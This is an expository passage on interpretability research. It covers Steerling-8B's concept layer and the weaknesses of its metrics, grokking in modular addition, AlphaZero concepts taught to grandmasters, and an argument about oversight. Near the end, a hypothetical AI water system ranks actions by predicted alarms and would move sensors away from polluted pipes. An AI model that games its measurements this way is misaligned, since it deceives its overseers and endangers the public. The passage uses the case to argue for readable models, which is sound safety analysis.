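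Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no such rule. Some may have meanings that the rules cannot express, since the rules mostly concern the current token and its neighbours and could not easily identify, for example, a phrase that refers to a person. The pass rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the sparse models always had higher pass rates. Even a full set of rules would not explain how the model reaches an answer, because each rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

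## Steerling-8B, a language model that outputs through named concepts

Researchers who train a sparse model still have to find out afterwards what its neurons and weights do. The AI company Guide Labs instead listed 33,732 named concepts first, then trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to express its output in terms of them. It released the model in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built and tested it at Guide Labs and describe the work in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, so their measurements are the developer's own.

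### A concept layer before the output

Most language models write one token after another, but Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns by filling gaps in text. During training, the algorithm masks some of the tokens and the model predicts them. To write, the model starts with a block of 64 masks, fills in the position where it is most confident, and repeats this until the block is full.

For each position, a transformer with 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. An ordinary model would calculate the score of every possible token directly from *h*. Steerling first splits *h* into three parts:

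*h* = Σ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + Σ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ + ε

*K*ᵢ is a learned list of 4,096 numbers that stands for named concept *i*, and its activation *k*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the concept counts. *U*ⱼ and *u*ⱼ play the same roles for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model forms in training without any labels. The remainder ε is whatever is left of *h*. The score of a token *y* is *h* multiplied by a list of weights *W*_y, so it splits in the same way:

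score(*y*) = Σ *k*ᵢ(*K*ᵢ·*W*_y) + Σ *u*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ·*W*_y) + ε·*W*_y

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text so far is "The central bank raised interest" and *y* is "rates". The concept "monetary policy" has an activation of 0.8 and would add 5 points at full activation, so it contributes 4.0. A concept for news reports contributes 0.5, the unnamed concepts together contribute 2.5 and the remainder contributes 1.0, for a score of 8.0. If a user lowers "monetary policy" to 0.4 and changes nothing else, the score falls to exactly 6.0. The edit also changes the scores of other tokens, which she can calculate the same way. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at any position.

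The design extends the concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced for image models that used only named concepts. Later models that generate data added an unnamed channel. Other researchers built concept bottleneck language models for narrow tasks, such as sorting news stories into world, sport, business and technology. Backpack language models attach "sense vectors" to each token instead of using named concepts. According to Madsen and colleagues, all of these models are much smaller than Steerling and have far fewer concepts.

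### Where the concepts came from

People labelled the concepts in the bird photographs and knee X-rays. A trillion tokens of text is too much to label by hand, so Guide Labs used other language models to label the concepts.

It cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A model from the company Mistral wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. For example, a passage about finding rare Pokémon got tags such as "gaming", "informational-guide" and "technical". This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.

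A clustering algorithm then sorted the tags by meaning into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would be in the same group. The Mistral model rated each group's coherence, and Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 groups. The model gave each remaining group a name and a one-sentence description, and merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added about 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups, and topics relevant to alignment. Science accounts for 38% of the list, technology and social science for 15% each, and medicine for 8%.

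Finally, Guide Labs trained a smaller model to apply these labels and ran it on 11 billion chunks of training text. The Mistral model, which had also named the concepts, graded a sample of the labels from 1 to 5. They averaged 2.94, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present in the chunk, so the typical label is relevant but not precise. People who graded smaller samples of tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

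The labels apply to whole chunks, so Steerling has to learn for itself which tokens express a concept. The training loss combines the activations *k* of the masked tokens *t* in a chunk:

probability that the concept is present = 1 − Π(1 − *k*ₜ)

If two tokens each have an activation of 0.5 and the rest have 0, the probability is 0.75. Training pushes the probability towards 1 if the chunk has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

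### Testing the names on people

A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless group of tags. To check for this, Madsen and colleagues sampled 100 concepts from across the subject areas. For each one they listed words that are unusually common in the chunks with that label, as measured by

lift = (frequency of the word in chunks with the label) / (frequency in all chunks)

Nine people saw only these words. They named each list they were given and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52, with 55% of ratings at 4 or 5 and 17% at 1 or 2. Agreement was moderate. Everyone agreed about whether the words were coherent for 53% of the concepts, and the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43.

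In a second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where the names came from and never rated their own.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' list | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The listed name beat a participant's name in about 62% of paired comparisons. This is good evidence that the naming method works on the whole, though the comparison was slightly uneven because the participants saw only the word lists, while the Mistral model had seen the tags. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't validate each concept, that some concepts need expertise the raters may have lacked, and that the raters saw no source documents.

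The study also tested the names against the training text, not the trained model. People can agree that "monetary policy" fits a set of passages even if the variable with that name in Steerling has come to represent something else.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues formally define "inherently interpretable" using five conditions. Under their definition, a model is interpretable only with respect to a particular kind of explanation and a particular set of changes a user might make, such as masking an input token or editing a concept's activation.

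| Condition | What it requires | What secures it in Steerling |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output | Architecture |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change to within a tolerance ξ | Architecture, for edits to the final sum |
| Validity | The change leaves the model in a state that its training covered | Training |
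| Interpretation | Each name accurately describes what its variable encodes | Needs measurement |
| Coverage | The explained part makes up at least a share ζ of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest | Needs measurement |

To agree, the predicted and observed changes in a token's score must differ by at most ξ. In the interest-rate example, both were −2.0, so ξ can be zero. Masking an input token is a valid change because the model was trained on masked inputs throughout. Most language models were never trained on blank inputs, so their response to one may reveal little about what the missing word contributed.

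The first three conditions are about what a variable does, and the last two are about what people say about it. Leakage breaks only the interpretation condition. If a variable called "sports" also encodes gender, the explanation still predicts the effect of editing it, but the variable's name misleads the reader.

The definition doesn't set values for ξ and ζ, so a developer could satisfy it with a very low coverage threshold. A mostly unreadable model can also meet the other conditions. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole of Steerling.

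### What the remainder can hide

The sum in Steerling is exact by definition, because the remainder is *h* minus the concept parts. The total would still be *h* if someone replaced all 33,732 concept vectors with random numbers. Unless someone intervenes, the output is the same as if the model had skipped the concept layer and used *h* directly. Editing a concept changes the output only if the remainder keeps its old value, since recalculating the remainder would cancel the edit.

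This makes nativeness a weaker guarantee than in a bottleneck with no other route to the output. In the comment *Steerling-8B*, in *simulus shortform*, a pseudonymous forum writer worried that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. Training does give the concepts some influence, because it randomly deletes parts of the remainder so that the model can't depend on it too heavily, and often replaces the model's own concept activations with the recorded labels before calculating the output.

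Madsen and colleagues measure coverage as

(|named part| + |unnamed part|) / (|named part| + |unnamed part| + |remainder|)

where each part is its contribution to the token's score. They report this and three other measures after the main training run, after a shorter second run, and after training the model to follow instructions.

| Measure | Main run | Second run | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
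| Share of the score from concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it favours (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Error in detecting concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The 87.6% combines named and unnamed concepts, so it is an upper limit on the share that comes from named ones. In the interest-rate example, the two together supply 7.0 of the 8.0 points, or 87.5%, but the named concepts alone supply 4.5 points, or 56%. If the named concepts had supplied 0.5 points and the unnamed ones 6.5, the share would still be 87.5%, but a person could read almost none of it.

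Even a small remainder can matter. When Madsen and colleagues removed it from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share rose to 100% by construction, but the model's predictions became much worse. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, fell from about 36% to 31%. They decided to keep the remainder. The remainder can also determine individual answers. If two tokens score 8.0 and 7.8, and the remainder, which nobody can read, contributes 1.0 to the first and nothing to the second, then the first token wins only because of the remainder.

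### Whether leakage can recur

Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage gets worse when a list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. A language model's list is bound to leave something out. Suppose Steerling has to complete "17 × 24 =" and then "17 × 25 =", and a concept called "multiplication" is equally active both times. The concept adds the same amount to a given digit's score in both cases, so it can't help the model choose between 408 and 425. The difference has to come from other concepts, the remainder, or leakage, which here means small variations in the activations of named concepts.

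Replacing the model's activations with the recorded labels during training guards against hidden information, because a label can't carry any. Guide Labs did this at every step at first, then less often, and not at all by the end of the second run, since no labels are available when the model is in use. In an experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the match between concepts' names and the tokens they favoured stalled at about 2.6 when the team phased the labels out early, compared with 3.7 when it kept using them half the time. Accuracy hardly differed, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the weaker match. In Steerling, the match held up after the labels were gone, perhaps because it had been established by then.

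However, none of the four measures would reliably detect leakage. The overlap measure compares the named part with the unnamed part, so it would show no overlap if "sports" encoded gender and no unnamed concept did. It also detects only linear relations. Even by this measure, the two parts became less separate during instruction training.

The match score comes from the Mistral model, which rated how well the tokens that each concept raises most fit the concept's name. A score of 3.8 means that most of them fit, with some noise. The score would reveal a concept that had drifted far from its name, but not one that also encoded other information in the difference between 0.6 and 0.7.

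The detection error of 0.002 is little evidence that the model detects the right concepts, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. In Guide Labs' tests, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk. At that rate, a program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have an error just over 0.002.

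A more direct test, following Koh and colleagues and Margeloiu and colleagues, would be to replace the activations in the finished model with the true labels, or round them to 0 or 1, and see how much the predictions change. A large loss of accuracy would suggest that the exact values carried extra information.

### Steering through a concept

If a concept's vector represents what its name says, adding the vector should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 random concepts. They added each concept's vector to the transformer's internal values at several layers, so the change passed through the ordinary network before it reached the concept layer. They did not edit the final sum, because the effect of doing so is exactly predictable. The Mistral model graded each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for how well it read.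 The last column gives the harmonic mean of the two grades, which is low if either grade is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after the second run | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the concept more prominent in the text than prompting did, but the text read worse. After the main run, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a failure of validity, because the model's training had not included injected vectors. In the second run, they trained it to activate the injected concept and to favour words typical of that concept. Steering improved, but its combined score was still about the same as the score from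 prompting the earlier version. The later results are also weaker evidence about what the concepts mean, since the model had been trained to produce the right words.

Suppressing a concept takes more than subtracting its vector. The vector raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting it reverses both effects. When the team subtracted the vector for "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, which shows that the concept's name doesn't describe everything its vector does. The team now lowers only the scores of tokens that the concept would have raised.

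Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes suppressing concepts to make the model safer. In its example, a prompt leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices, and a user finds the responsible concepts and suppresses them without retraining. The 72-concept benchmark doesn't test this, because it measures only whether steering can bring a concept into a text.

In at least one outside test, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) set Steerling's concept activations to chosen values and also studied Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model. According to its title, such methods cannot correct language models' errors "despite near-perfect internal representations". This is discouraging for control through concepts, but the study describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, while Guide Labs puts only 8% of them under medicine. Because the study misreads the concept list,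 it may not be a fair test of the model.

### Scale and performance

Guide Labs claims that interpretability costs a small, fixed amount at any scale and that it improves as models grow. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of model, diffusion models and ordinary ones that predict the next token, each with and without the concept layer. The models had between 9 million and 5.7 billion parameters before the concept layer was added. For each kind, they fitted the lowest loss reachable with an amount of computation *C* by

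loss = *a* × *C*^α

For diffusion models, α was −0.053 without the concept layer and −0.072 with it, so ten times more computation would cut the loss by about 11% without concepts and 15% with them. For ordinary models, α went from −0.060 to −0.070 with the layer. The models with concepts appear to catch up as they grow, but the researchers warn that this may be misleading because the concept layer puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that larger ones mostly lack. Every model has the same number of concepts, so the layer grows more slowly than the rest of the network. It makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling.

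These results suggest that the penalty for adding concepts isn't growing over the range they cover, but the range is narrow. The computing budgets that Madsen and colleagues list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for models without concepts and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ for models with them. The two sets therefore overlap only across a factor of ten, though Madsen and colleagues describe the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times more than the largest of these budgets. A fuller formula fitted to the small models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72. But the comparison includes no model of Steerling's size without a concept layer, so it can't show how much the layer raised the loss at that size.

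In the small models, all four interpretability measures improved with more computation. But during Steerling's main training run, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply in the last third, and the match between names and tokens peaked in the first third. The finished model's overlap was 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 predicted by a formula based on computation alone. However, it is much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a formula that used model size and amount of text separately, and that formula fitted the small models more closely.

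The developer claims that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average of peer models trained on 2 to 16 times more compute. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), had compared it with models trained on 2 to 7 times more data. The table gives average percentage scores on seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base | Instructions |
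|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, which puts Steerling 6.2 points, or about 11%, behind and is consistent with the claim. The instruction-trained models average 45.4, and Steerling is 26% below that. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the concept layer and how much from less computation and different training data. Guide Labs attributes some of the base model's weaknesses to too little mathematics and code in the main run and to a schedule that masked too many tokens. The results are reasonable evidence that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but they don't show that the layer doesn't reduce performance.

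### The transformer below the concept layer

The pneumonia model is also a sum of terms, but a doctor can look up the value that goes into each one, such as the patient's age. In Steerling, 32 layers of an ordinary dense transformer compute the activation of "monetary policy" from the whole text. A user can see that the concept had an activation of 0.8 and added 4.0 to the score, but not why the activation was 0.8. The transformer that computed it is a black box, with far too many connections to trace as researchers did in weight-sparse models.

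Steerling offers two other kinds of explanation, but neither is exact in the way the sum is. One estimates how much an input token mattered. A program starts from the mask and moves in small steps towards the real token, recording how sensitive the output is at each step. Starting from the mask makes the estimate more meaningful than in most models, but it still summarises the transformer's behaviour without showing the intermediate computations.

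The other explanation lists passages from the training data that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues say that this measures similarity, not influence, so a passage can top the list without having affected what the model learned. They also argue that the similarities reflect how the model itself represents the text if the same network produces both the prediction and the representations being compared. In the finished system, however, a different model represents the stored passages, and a small trained network converts Steerling's representations to match.

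The concepts mostly describe what a passage is about or how it is written. They are useful for finding out which topics influenced a sentence, but they leave out the steps of an argument or a calculation. Only eight of the 33,732 labels are specifically about alignment, which may also limit what an overseer can learn. A concept such as "persuasion" could show that a reply is about persuasion or is written persuasively, but not whether the model had worked out that this particular user was easy to persuade.

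## Neural networks that solve problems by methods people do not use

Nobody can yet follow the transformer underneath Steerling's concept layer, but researchers have worked out how a few much smaller networks operate, though none was designed to be readable. One of them adds numbers using trigonometry. Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is too large to trace in that way, but researchers have extracted individual ideas from it and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

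### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 113, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 − 113 = 13. Their main network had one layer with 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

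The network soon got every training sum right but failed on sums it had not seen, so it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network uses angles instead:

1. It turns each number *a* into the position of a clock hand, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The frequency *k* is the number of full turns the hand makes as *a* goes from 0 to 113. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
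2. It adds the two angles by means of the identities cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*). A hand that makes a full turn is back where it started, so there is no need to subtract 113.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which it calculates as cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.
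4. It combines the scores from the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The sum 7 + 8 on a 12-hour clock shows why one frequency is not enough. With *k* = 1, each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. Their cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives the cosine of the sum, 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives its sine, 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so the angle is 90°, or three o'clock. The table shows the scores for every answer, first with *k* = 1 and then with *k* = 5, where each hour is 150°.

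| Answer | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbours, but adding a second puts it at least one point above every other answer. On a clock with 113 hours, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 with a single frequency, so the network needs several.

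### Evidence for the mechanism

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that attention and neuron activity rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased, and then checked each step. The weights that turn neuron activity into scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, the sine and cosine for each of the five frequencies. The formulas cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) account for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neuron activity that these patterns pick out.

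The strongest evidence comes from changing the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency described the activity well. When the researchers replaced those neurons' outputs with the formula's values, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy stayed the same. Deleting everything from the output scores except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the deleted parts had been slightly harmful. Blocking the ten patterns instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

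This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most circuits in weight-sparse models, because the researchers tested the algorithm inside the full network. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to related mathematical operations, describes the algorithm as completely understandable. The explanation still has gaps, since 79 neurons fit the formulas less well.

Knowing the mechanism also explained the sudden jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output at earlier stages of training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, this harmed its performance on the training sums more and more, so the network was coming to rely on the new method. Its accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed in that period and jumped only later, as training removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says researchers have demonstrated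 such measurements most completely in grokking. But Nanda and colleagues could make these measurements only because they already knew the finished algorithm, and they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

### What is still strange about it

The method is mostly understandable once someone has explained it. Anyone who can read a clock already thinks of hours as points on a circle, and the identities are standard trigonometry. The method seems odd mainly because people have an easier one. They know that 55 comes after 54, but the network received 113 symbols in no order and had to learn the circular pattern from the answers. Doing one of its sums by hand would take over a thousand multiplications, so the method falls outside Michie's human window even though people can understand it.

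Some details of the network's method, such as its use of frequency 14, have no explanation beyond how its training happened to go. Because 113 is prime, a hand moving at any frequency from 1 to 112 visits all 113 positions, and nothing about the task favours 14 over 15.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change during training as a move from rote memorisation to principled understanding. That is reasonable for sums modulo 113, but the network learns a narrower principle than a person does. A student who understands modular addition can immediately work modulo 114, but the network can't, because it has no symbol for the extra number and all its angles are multiples of 1/113 of a turn.

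Other networks learn the same task differently. Zhong and colleagues found that transformers place the numbers on circles and then use one of two algorithms, according to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024). One, the "Clock", adds the angles as described above. *Clustering and Alignment* calls the other, the "Pizza", unfamiliar but interpretable.

The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 7 and 8 and of 6 and 9 both lie in the direction 225°. The midpoint of 0 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. All pairs that add up to 3 on the clock have midpoints on this one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line, like the cuts through a pizza. Numbers on nearly opposite sides of the clock have a midpoint close to the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart, so the network has to rely on other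 frequencies for those pairs.

Both methods give the right answers, so accuracy on test sums cannot show which one a network uses. Whether they count as different depends on the level of description. Both put numbers on circles and compare angles, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that both use a single abstract algorithm. Predicting which pairs a damaged network will get wrong would still require knowing which version it uses.

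### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Much of what it learned is familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read from the network's internal values.

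In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have. They started from positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since ideas learned late in training are more likely to be new. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines its search had considered.

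AlphaZero's network describes each position by a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a second list, *v*. They look for a *v* with as few nonzero entries as possible that makes *v*·*z* higher at each step of the line AlphaZero chose than at the same step of the weaker lines. As an invented example, suppose *z* has three entries. The chosen line goes through (2, 5, 1) and (4, 5, 0), and a weaker line goes through (1, 5, 1) and (1, 6, 0). The list *v* = (1, 0, 0) gives 2 and 4 for the chosen line and 1 and 1 for the weaker one. AlphaZero may have chosen its line because of whatever the first entry measures.

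This procedure produces many candidates, some of which are familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They picked a version that agreed with the finished program's best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This training improved it much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The rule for picking the earlier version eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. No people were involved at this stage, so that figure does not estimate how many concepts people could never learn.

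The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each *v* from the main patterns in the network's descriptions of grandmaster games, and again from the patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

It's reasonable to call the remaining concepts unusual in human play, but the filter can't show that no player knows them. Game records show only the moves people made, and a grandmaster may understand an idea without having had a chance to use it.

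### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

One concept involves using an opponent's weakness to improve the position of one's own pieces. In one puzzle, a grandmaster placed a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White is better after this sacrifice but would be losing if the black pawn had not moved.

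Schut and colleagues tested such concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

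| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but nearly half of the total gain came from the first, who had started with the lowest possible score. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, two losses and three ties averaging 0.85 would give a standard error of at least about 0.32. Even at 0.32, the average gain would be more than twice the standard error, so chance alone is not the most likely explanation.

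The larger problem is that the study had no control group. The players may have improved because the second set of puzzles happened to be easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. They may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think players at this level are less susceptible to such priming because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas, but acknowledge that it could explain part of the gain and call the study a proof of concept. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then tried the same final puzzles. The researchers made a similar comparison with the earlier versions of AlphaZero, but not with people.

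It is also unclear what the players learned. One described an idea behind the bishop concept as useful but "not natural", and a player's score on that concept rose from zero to two out of four. Yet Schut and colleagues say it may not be clear what the concept's example positions have in common. Their best account relates the concept to known ones, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces. The addition network uses a known algorithm in a way that seems odd, whereas the chess players may have learned to apply a concept that nobody can define.

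### Machine concepts and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of concept that a network might have and people lack: machine concepts, which people could learn, and alien concepts, which nobody could translate into terms that people understand. They conjecture that alien concepts are few. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism states that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, meaning those that succeed on cases they did not train on. They argue that research into networks' mechanisms cannot succeed unless this conjecture is true, which is a good reason to want it to be true but not evidence that it is.

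Offert (2017) is more pessimistic in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*. He calls the internal states of networks "non-concepts", which have no intuitive equivalent and which people can describe only by what they are not. For example, a program that represents words as points in space may solve an analogy with a point that lies between two words and matches neither. Offert sees no general way to make such states readable.

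A missing word is a weak obstacle because people can describe an idea in a sentence or invent a term for it, though he is probably right that no picture or single word will always be enough. Someone who looked at one neuron's activity in the addition network for a few sums would not understand it. Nanda and colleagues made it understandable by describing it in terms of frequencies, a concept that mathematicians already had. A reader who knew no trigonometry might have concluded that the network was alien.

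Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise say that the best explanation depends on the concepts the reader already has, so one person may be able to learn a concept that seems alien to another.

### What would count as evidence

One successful lesson is enough to show that a concept is not alien, provided people learned the concept itself. Nanda and colleagues checked that their algorithm matched the network's intermediate steps. The grandmasters' scores show only that they chose AlphaZero's moves more often, possibly for different reasons. A stricter test would change the entries in *z* that make up a concept and ask the players to predict how AlphaZero's choice would change.

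We cannot infer from either network how common alien concepts are. Researchers chose modular addition because it is simple and they already had a mathematical theory for it. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that another program could learn. To estimate the share of alien concepts, researchers would need to draw a random sample of concepts from a network, try to teach each one to experts, and compare the results with a control group. If nearly all the lessons worked, that would strongly support the conjecture.

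A failure to find human concepts in a network is harder to interpret. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". These representations may not be alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because nobody tested whether people could learn them.

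The evidence that a concept is alien would be stronger if other networks learned it quickly from a few examples, while experts failed to learn it despite plenty of time and several methods of teaching. The networks' success would show that there is a pattern to learn. The experts' failure would not prove the concept alien, because they might still learn it with a better notation. The case would get stronger as more teaching methods failed, especially if people could learn other concepts from the same network.

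### Methods that take too much memory or time

People can also be unable to carry out a method that contains no new ideas. A student could learn the addition network's method in an afternoon but would need a computer to use it regularly.

Schut and colleagues similarly distinguish three reasons a chess program may be stronger than people: it calculates more, it uses familiar knowledge in new ways, or it uses knowledge that people don't have. They tried to find concepts behind the last two, since people cannot be taught to calculate as fast as a machine.

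Helping people with the calculation should show why they fail to find a move. If a grandmaster who knows the idea of provoking the pawn can find AlphaZero's move when she has a computer to check variations, then memory or time was the obstacle. If she still cannot tell which variations are worth checking, she has not grasped the idea. Schut and colleagues gave their players limited time and showed them fixed solutions. They suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would help to separate these two causes of failure.

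The two can be hard to separate when a concept is very long. Suppose a network judges positions by a rule with a million unrelated exceptions. A person could understand any one exception but could not remember them all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following earlier philosophers, connect understanding with compression, which means finding regularities that allow a shorter description. A list without regularities has no shorter description, so it contains no hidden idea to translate. An alien concept would have to be compact for the network but impossible for people to grasp even with unlimited time and paper. Neither the addition network nor the AlphaZero study has produced an example.

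## Whether alignment requires models that reason as people do

A grandmaster can follow AlphaZero's advice without understanding it, because the rest of the game will show whether the move was good. People who oversee more general AI systems may not be able to wait for the result, so some want systems whose reasoning they can read. Whether that reasoning also has to be familiar depends on how they plan to use it.

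### The argument step by step

The case for readable models in alignment has five steps.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. An overseer can read the computation behind the model's behaviour | Faithfulness, and a description short enough to read |
| 2. She can work out what the model pursues | Faithfulness, and a goal she can put into terms she understands |
| 3. She can predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tried | Faithfulness, and a description short enough to apply |
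| 4. She can judge whether that behaviour would be acceptable | A goal and consequences in familiar terms |
| 5. She can correct the model if it would not be | Faithfulness to make the change, and step 4 to choose it |

Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply. Its overseer reads the computation and finds that the system ranks actions by how few contamination alarms it predicts they will cause. Cleaning the water would reduce alarms, and so would moving the sensors away from polluted pipes. So far the system has only cleaned the water, because it has had no way to move the sensors. The overseer predicts that it will move them once it can, sees that this would be dangerous, and changes the ranking to use water samples that the system can't influence.

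People can predict a model's behavior even when it doesn't reason as they do. Gao and colleagues predicted that their sparse model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones because it judged nesting by an average, which hardly anyone would do.

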